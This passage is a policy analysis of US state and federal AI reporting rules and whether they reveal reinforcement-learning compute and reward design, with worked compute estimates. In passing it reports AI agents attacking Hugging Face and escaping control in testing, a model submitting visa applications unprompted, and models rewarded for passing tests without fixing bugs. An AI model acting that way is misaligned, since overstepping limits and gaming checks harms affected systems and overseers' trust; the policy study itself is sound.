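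No penalty under SB 53 appears to be on record. California sued OpenAI under older laws in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance, although an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles the SB 53 violation of not complying with one's framework. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

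The lawsuit might reveal more about RL than any SB 53 filing. It concerns how OpenAI trains and tests its models, so the state's lawyers could seek training records through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A judge might seal much of that material, and it would cover only OpenAI.

### Training data under AB 2013

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation on their websites about the data they used for training. According to the legislature's digest to SB 53, this duty has applied since 1 January 2026 to systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, and it applies again when a developer substantially modifies a system. Whether the law covers RL tasks is unsettled. A collection of coding problems bought from a supplier is data used to train the model, so a cautious company would mention it. Rollouts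 are as hard to classify here as they are for the EU's public summary. The script that scores them is software, which people would not ordinarily call training data. A developer could therefore document that a model practised on coding problems without disclosing how many attempts the model made or what earned a high score.

### What changed in 2026

California passed dozens of AI and privacy bills in 2026, but none appears to have changed what SB 53's reports must contain. The most relevant are AB 1405 and SB 813. They establish a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These organisations could in principle check a company's statements about its training.

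OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 can already apply to an incident during an RL run, but it doesn't expressly require developers to monitor the run for one. A model can break into a computer system during a rollout as easily as during a test. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor what the model did but still wouldn't have to disclose what they had rewarded.

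Legislators introduced two broader bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. The Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

The other bill, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make leading developers publish monthly, independently verified reports on their use of compute. It would also cap the share of compute they devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, and make them wait before using new models internally to train others (Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes both limits). Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor.

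These monthly reports would be the first in California to contain compute figures, but their categories would not show RL compute separately. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the categories as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. A developer could count its refusal training as risk mitigation and nearly all its other RL as research and development, in the same figure as pre-training.

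## What New York's RAISE Act changes and adds

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's SB 53. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds, counts RL towards the 10^26 operations in the same way, and requires much the same framework and transparency report. Unlike SB 53, it also lets a state office add to what developers must report.

### How the bill changed

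State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first text of the act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in March 2025. Legislators revised it twice before passing it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the entire June text and moved the act's start date to 1 January 2027.

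| Provision | March 2025 | First revision | Passed June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly filing of total compute cost | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repeatable records of safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| State access to the unredacted safety protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
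| Ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coverage of distilled models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | No | No | Yes |
| Registration and ownership statement | No | No | No | Yes |
| Power to add reporting requirements | No | No | No | Yes |

Legislators deleted the RAISE Act's audit requirement before the June vote, but it still often causes confusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the audit among the act's requirements when Hochul signed the bill. That description matches the bill's first revision, which the New York State Senate still hosts.

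The compute filing was the only dropped duty that would have directly required developers to report a fact about training. They would have sent the attorney general the total cost of the compute used to train their frontier models, at average market prices for cloud computing. Suppose the developer of the 1.02 × 10^26 model uses chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at $2 an hour. If pre-training runs at 40% of that peak, it takes 62.5 million chip-hours and costs $125 million. RL tends to leave chips idle for longer. If it runs at 15%, it takes about 22 million chip-hours and costs $44 million. RL then accounts for 12% of the operations but 26% of the cost. The filing would have shown neither percentage, only a total that combined this model's $169 million with the compute costs of the developer's other frontier models.

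The March text also capped fines at 5% of this reported total for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The developer in the example could have been fined about $8.5 million for a first violation, and would have had a reason to report the lowest total it could defend.

By June, the bill no longer required the filing, but compute cost still helped determine which models it covered. The version legislators voted on, also on the New York State Senate's website, counted only the cost of "the final training run". It is unclear whether that run would have included RL done after pre-training.

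An auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill, and could have seen unredacted materials where necessary. None of the bill's duties specifically concerned training methods. If a developer relied on refusal training as a safeguard, the auditor might have needed to examine it, but would have had little reason to ask what the model was rewarded for in coding tasks.

The test records would have shown even less about training. The bill required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. Someone who obtained the records could have rerun a test for deception and judged how good the test was. The bill gave the state access on request to the safety protocol, but not to the test records.

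The employee protections might have revealed more about reward design than any of these. They covered ordinary employees, such as an engineer who writes scoring scripts, and contractors who work on safety. Any of them could have told the attorney general about a practice they reasonably believed posed a substantial risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final act has no such protections, so employees must rely on New York's general whistleblower law, whereas California's SB 53 protects safety staff.

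The June text would also have required developers to report more incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It made no exception for evaluations and did not require actual injury, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified. The final act adopted California's narrower definition.

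### What differs from California

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the scheme. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Although the department's examiners can inspect a bank's books, the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no right to inspect a developer's training records.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states require the same contents, so New York will receive reports sooner, but they may not contain more information. Three days is rarely enough to trace a model's behaviour back to its training, and developers can amend a report later but, as in California, don't have to.

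Large developers also send their internal-use summaries to DIGIT. A developer that wants a schedule other than quarterly needs DIGIT's agreement, while in California it only has to inform the state. DIGIT may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in other states might then see training details that a developer had volunteered only to New York. The summaries are exempt from New York's public records law, so the public could not see those details.

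The requirement to register has no counterpart in SB 53. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts in it change materially, and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. The statement gives:

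- the company's names and its addresses in the state
- three people whom officials can contact with questions
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns at least half

None of these items describes a model or its training, and the statement need not include a compute figure. But DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, all of which accept that they are above both the compute and revenue thresholds. If the developer of the 1.02 × 10^26 model left out the compute used to generate rollouts and decided that it needn't register, rivals and journalists could at least notice that the company was missing from the list.

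DIGIT can fine an unregistered company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. That is $365,000 a year, which a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford. DIGIT would first have to show that the model was over the threshold, and the act doesn't expressly let it demand the company's calculation.

For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum stays at $1 million. A New York framework must also describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required topic. California's SB 53 doesn't include the phrase "in detail", and this addition might help New York's attorney general challenge a vague framework, though not one that merely omits reinforcement learning.

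### What the office can add by regulation

Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to adopt rules as needed to implement the act (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). DIGIT could use this power to specify how developers should add up their training compute, including whether to count the compute used to generate and score rollouts. Such a rule would settle whether the act covers the model trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

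Under the second sentence, DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that doing so will promote safety and transparency, in keeping with the purpose of the act. It could require confidential filings, public documents or both. The legislature gave three examples, which do not limit the power: information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. The examples do not include training methods or compute, but the sentence does not exclude them.

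Although the wording is loose in places, a court would probably read the power to "consider" a requirement as allowing DIGIT to adopt it. A developer could argue that the power to consider a requirement isn't a power to impose one, but that reading would make the sentence almost pointless, since an office needs no permission to consider something. The legislature's findings, which the New York State Senate prints with the amendments, also support a broad reading. In them, the legislature calls "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" by developers necessary to inform the government and the public.

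A developer could raise a harder objection to a new compute filing, based on the bill's history. New York's highest court sometimes annuls regulations in which an agency has made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature, as it did in 2014 with New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. The court considers, among other things, whether legislators had already tried and failed to agree on the matter. The developer could point out that legislators proposed a compute filing in March 2025 and then deleted it. DIGIT could reply that the same legislature later gave it an open-ended power to ask for information.

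The power covers only information, so DIGIT can't use it to limit how much RL a developer does or to ban a type of reward. The section also concerns general rules, so it is a poor substitute for the EU AI Office's power to send one company questions about one model. If a developer ignored a new reporting rule, the attorney general could probably seek the usual penalties, because they apply to any document "required to be published or transmitted" under the act. The act exempts only incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests, so a developer would have to rely on general protections, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep a new kind of filing private.

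DIGIT may also be able to seek information through the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, that phrase would let DIGIT put almost any question on the registration form. But a court might limit it to the kind of facts the act lists, such as names, addresses and owners.

### Where things stand

DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November, it opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), which quotes the governor's announcement.

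A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, on 17 November according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) describes the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, as part of the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit's staff will also work on data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety.

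It is unclear whether DIGIT has begun drafting additional reporting requirements. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a requirement proposed in December would not ordinarily become final before the act takes effect. Developers' first filings will probably follow only the text of the act.

Governor Hochul has signalled that more legislation may follow. She said in September that the state could require an AI "kill switch", and in November that AI regulation would be a key topic of the next State of the State address, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*. Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, describes a separate bill that would extend the RAISE Act. A kill-switch requirement would let someone stop a model but would not make its developer disclose how it was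 trained.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, alongside the California and New York laws. How much an outside audit in any of these states could reveal about RL would depend on what the auditor had to check. An auditor confirming that a developer had followed its published framework would need training records only if the framework included commitments about training. Confirming a compute total would require figures for every stage, including RL, but the auditor would not need to know what the training rewarded.

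## United States federal reporting rules, from the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

No federal law requires AI developers to report how they train their models. A federal reporting duty existed from October 2023 to January 2025. Under it, officials could write their own questions for developers, which neither California's law nor New York's allows.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that are very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies that were developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to report on an ongoing basis about:

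- any current or planned activities "related to training, developing, or producing" the model, including how the company protected the training process from sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

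The order went into far more detail about tests than about training, for which the only item it specified was security. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

The reporting duty initially used the compute thresholds already described, 10^26 operations for most models, but the Secretary could replace them without congressional approval.

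Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained a model on it. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each. Running at 40% of its peak, such a cluster would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

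Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a model above the threshold, perhaps before anyone did. They would have learned nothing about RL from these reports, because a company can use the same chips for pre-training, RL or serving customers.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden needed authority from Congress to create a reporting duty, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

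In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department argued that the government needed to know which companies were building dual-use foundation models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. The department reasoned that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make these products much better.

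This argument covers much of what safety researchers want to know, but the department's purpose was to find out whether the armed forces could depend on a model. A question about scheming would fit that purpose, since a model that hides its aims is not dependable, but general questions about how developers train their models might not.

### The survey of January 2024

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company described its RL.

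The replies probably concerned plans and clusters more than finished models. Even in September 2024, BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also noted that the threshold for models was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". Anything the companies reported about RL would be out of date, because most of the growth in RL came later.

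### How the proposed rule would have worked

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to turn the one-off survey into a regular procedure. The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and to anyone else located in the United States. It had no revenue test. A person or company would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

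- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data. It also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, but tripled the minimum network speed between them. The speed requirement matters for RL because a company can generate rollouts at several sites with fairly slow connections between them, and those sites would not have counted as a single cluster.

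The procedure had five steps:

1. The company emails a notification to BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, covering the following six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions, which it must answer within 30 days.
3. If a notification or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it after BIS points this out, and another 14 days each time it is still incomplete.
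4. If BIS needs an answer clarified, the company has seven days to reply but can ask for longer.
5. Once the company has no more qualifying activities, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters and can then stop.

A developer planning to start a large pre-training run in May 2025 would have had to notify BIS by 15 January. Every notification would have led to questions from BIS. If BIS had sent them on 1 February, the answers would have been due by 3 March, two months before the run began. The EU also expects notification before training starts, but a compute estimate and an explanation of the arithmetic are enough unless officials make a separate request.

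BIS estimated that the reporting would take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person. That labor would cost very little compared with a training run of this size.

Because the rule counted operations per training run, it could miss RL. The developer of the 1.02 × 10^26 model used 9.0 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 for RL. If it treated these as two runs, neither was above the threshold. A company that had finished a much larger pre-training run might also have confirmed that it had no qualifying activities while it continued RL for another year. BIS would then have had no new notification to prompt its questions.

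### Whether the questions could have reached rewards

RL is a kind of training, so "activities related to training" covers it on any ordinary reading. The rule's list of topics was also only a minimum. BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the order's three topics and a fourth, added by the rule, that covered other information about safety and reliability. BIS could have asked what share of training compute went to RL, how long the tasks were, and what earned a high score. It could have sent American developers the questions drafted earlier for the EU's AI Office with few changes.

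As one reason for the rule, the department wrote that the government needed to know how companies "are training those models to respond to different kinds of inputs", because unreliable products could cause accidents that injure or kill people. This is close to asking what behaviour companies reward in training. A coding agent that has learned to pass tests without fixing the bug is unreliable in this way, so BIS could have argued that defence contractors needed to know whether RL had rewarded such behaviour.

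But the rule did not oblige BIS to ask about rewards, and a company asked only a general question could have given a general answer, such as "We plan one pre-training run of about 1.5 × 10^26 operations from May to September, followed by post-training on our own cluster." BIS could then have asked what the post-training consisted of. However, the seven-day questions were for clarifying earlier answers, so a company might have objected to answering questions on a new topic, such as how it scored written reasoning, before its next notification.

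Companies would have had reason to answer, because wilfully refusing to provide information required under the Defense Production Act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The threat of prison is more serious for an executive than the fine, which is trivial for a large developer.

BIS could have learned a great deal about how developers use RL, but the public would not have seen the answers. The act prohibits officials from publishing confidential information gathered this way unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

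### Objections from both directions

The Future of Life Institute's comment on the rule, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), recommended that BIS broaden the quarterly reports to give a more accurate picture of red-teaming results and safety practices. The institute also proposed a registry of chips and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies. Of these proposals, the employee channel would have been the most likely to reveal how companies design rewards, since an engineer who writes scoring scripts could have used it without waiting for BIS to ask about them.

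The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued in a policy brief that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority under the Defense Production Act. It said Biden was using the act to regulate software, whereas earlier presidents had used it for tangible problems of production and supply.

The objection is stronger against some uses of the act than others. Congress expressly allowed the president to collect information for studies of industry, and a survey of who is building large models is close to BIS's usual work. The act also defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security. Permanent quarterly reporting on the safety of commercial products is harder to describe as an industry study, and detailed questions about rewards would have been even harder to describe that way. No court appears to have ruled on the point before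 the order ended.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A Chinese or European developer with no American presence would not have had to notify BIS, even if it trained its model on rented American chips. Biden tried to close this gap elsewhere in section 4.2, using emergency powers that presidents had already invoked against foreign cyberattacks. The order required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making American cloud companies report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own criteria, a model fell into this category if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of the size described above.

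At a minimum, the report had to identify the customer and the training run. Cloud companies also had to obtain the same information from foreign resellers of their services, and stop supplying any reseller that did not provide it.

The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to include in each report the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and some information on "training practices", such as the type of chip. That phrase could cover RL, but a cloud company usually doesn't know what its customer is training a model to do. It knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, so it can roughly estimate compute with the hardware formula. It would have to ask the customer or inspect the customer's work to find out what share of that compute went to RL or what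 the customer rewarded, and many customers would object to either.

A foreign developer could also have pre-trained its model at home and rented American chips only for RL. If the RL took less than 10^26 operations, a cloud company that looked only at the rented run would have found nothing to report. If it took more, the company would have reported an estimate of the RL compute alone, which the filings required in the EU, California and New York do not normally provide.

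The department does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. The part on training runs depended entirely on Biden's order, while the part on verifying customers' identities was also based on an order from January 2021.

### The revocation and what followed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the reporting duties under the revoked order. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under that order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

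BIS had not finalised its rule when the order was revoked. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed it as a proposal two months earlier, and BIS does not appear to have finalised it since. The Defense Production Act does not mention AI and did not change when the order ended, so a later president could start a similar survey without new legislation.

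In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people from some kinds of compelled speech. A duty to publish a safety framework is probably more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a duty to send a confidential summary to an official.

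Section 6 of the White House's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* then required the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. In principle, the standard could require companies to report RL compute and reward design, but an order aimed at reducing state requirements is unlikely to lead to more detailed ones. The commission regulates communications, so its authority over how companies train models is also doubtful. No such standard appears to be in force.

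Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, gives the government limited access to some frontier models before release. Access is voluntary, and the order rules out any licence or clearance requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline would have given officials 90 days to assess each model, longer than the final order allows. Officials with access to a finished model can test its behaviour and might catch it cheating, but they would have to infer what its training rewarded.

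### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main federal commitments now in place are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a two-page accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

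Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from all of them.

Under the 2026 accord, companies promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" and to make sure their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could hardly do this without watching its RL runs, because during RL a model runs commands and may find a way out of its test environment. The company's monitoring records could show how often the model cheated for a higher score. An auditor who read a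 sample of rollouts to check the monitoring would see some of what the training rewarded.

However, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A control that flagged every attempted break-in would pass, even if the scoring scripts rewarded other kinds of cheating. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, so whatever the auditor learned about RL could stay with the company and its board.

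The choice of auditor matters too. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The accord requires auditors to be independent but doesn't specify what they must know or be able to see. An accounting firm that learned nothing about rewards might satisfy it by checking that the right people had signed the right forms.

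In October, the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents in which their models went rogue, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The instruction was prompted by an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, as a State Department spokesman confirmed to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Officials can learn from such reports that something went wrong, but a developer can describe an incident without explaining how training contributed to it.

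The task force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them. Every company made the same commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it could reveal about training |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing outside the company |
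| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | RL records, but only to the auditor and only if it examines monitoring during training |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Perhaps how the company watches its RL runs |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little outside the company, unless it publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Nothing outside the company |

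The roadmap is the only item that a company has to announce. The White House wants it to cover controls that monitor models' alignment and keep the models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In a detailed roadmap, a company might explain whether it reads its models' written reasoning during RL and whether it keeps the results out of the reward. But it could also meet the deadline with a short roadmap that promises "continuous monitoring throughout training".

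The accord's dates give little indication of when any information will become available. As Stan points out, a company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. A company that missed every date would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

The signatories accept in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. A law that only codified the four layers would make audits compulsory but would still not require a company to disclose its RL compute or its rewards.

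### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that go further than the accord. None had passed by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Main duties | Effect on state laws | How it could bring out facts about RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House draft | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years | Through the auditors, if they must examine training |
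| House bill on advanced AI developers | Transparency, incident reports and outside audits | Unclear | Through the public documents or the audit, depending on what each must cover |
| Senate draft | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Through lawsuits, or through the evidence officials need before blocking a model |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates also criticised it, and an AI safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the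 dangers of advanced AI.

Audits every six months would be frequent enough to follow a model through successive rounds of RL, which would improve on reporting only at release. However, the auditors could still look only at test results and security.

The House bill on advanced AI developers was among 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill is probably the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. It combines an audit with publication and incident-reporting duties similar to those in California and New York. Those duties do not cover reinforcement learning.

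The Senate draft, which Reuters described in September, would instead give AI companies a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If a company were sued for breaching that duty, the plaintiff could seek its training records, and a careless choice of reward might be evidence of the breach. A lawsuit would reveal these facts only after something had gone wrong. The draft's power to block a model might reveal them earlier, if officials could demand that the developer explain how it trained the model.

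Either approach to state law would probably reach SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate how companies develop frontier models. Someone who wants to learn about RL would lose little at first, because neither state asks about it now. But New York's DIGIT office could no longer use its power to add reporting requirements, which is currently the most direct way for an American regulator to require figures on RL without a new law or executive order. Whether the exchange was worthwhile would depend on whether Congress gave a federal agency a similar power.

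## Working back from the filings to RL scale and reward design

A completed *Model Documentation Form*, which the EU's AI Office can request, contains a compute total, a parameter count, a token count and a few hundred words on how the developer trained the model. The form has no field for the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning (RL), so an analyst would have to work it out from the other answers.

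The total alone isn't enough to calculate RL's share of training compute. A developer that uses 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 0.1 × 10^26 for RL reports the same total, 2.1 × 10^26, as one that uses 1.05 × 10^26 for each, but RL's share is about 5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Adding the parameter count isn't enough either. As *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out, a developer that has chosen a model size and a total compute budget can still divide that budget between pre-training and RL however it likes. The analyst also needs the number of pre-training tokens, which the form appears to supply.

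### Subtracting the pre-training

Suppose the form lists 4.0 × 10^11 parameters, 5.0 × 10^13 training tokens and a total of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. For a dense model, the standard formula 6·P·D puts pre-training at

6 × (4.0 × 10^11) × (5.0 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

That leaves 1.2 × 10^26, so half of the compute went to something else, which might be RL. Rounding on the form only widens this estimate to between 48% and 52%.

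The error in the total matters much more. The European Commission accepts an estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so the true total could be anywhere from 1.68 × 10^26 to 3.12 × 10^26. If pre-training took 1.2 × 10^26, everything else took between 29% and 62% of the total. The developer may have used anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 times as much compute after pre-training as during it.

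Many totals are probably more accurate than that. But a provider that explains its method clearly enough for the analyst to trust the remainder will usually have listed RL separately. The analyst therefore needs subtraction mostly for filings that explain their methods less clearly, where the result is least reliable.

This method can't detect a small RL share. If the same developer spends only 5% of its compute on RL, the true total is 1.26 × 10^26, which it rounds to 1.3 × 10^26. Subtraction gives an apparent share of 8%, with a range from below zero to 29% once the 30% margin is applied. If the developer had done no RL at all, it would have reported 1.2 × 10^26, and the same margin would have allowed a share of up to 23%. The analyst can be sure there was compute beyond pre-training only if the apparent share is above 30%.

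The increase in the total between two versions of the form is more reliable, though it covers only training added after the first version. If the total rises from 2.4 × 10^26 to 3.0 × 10^26, both figures include the same pre-training run, so an error in estimating that run cancels out. Because both figures are rounded, the increase could be between 0.5 × 10^26 and 0.7 × 10^26.

The analyst could also try the field for training time, because RL tends to leave chips idle. Suppose the developer used chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak throughout, a total of 2.4 × 10^26 operations takes about 7 × 10^6 chip-days. If half the operations were RL at 15% of peak, the figure rises to about 1 × 10^7 chip-days, a difference large enough to show up on the form. But an inefficient pre-training run can produce the same figure. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*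 puts DeepSeek's pre-training at only about 23% of peak, and at that rate the same total would also take about 1 × 10^7 chip-days with no RL.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula needs the number of parameters that process each token, but the form asks only for the total.

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when applied to the 37 billion parameters used per token. Using all 671 billion instead gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An analyst who subtracted this higher figure from an accurate total for training compute would get a large negative number.

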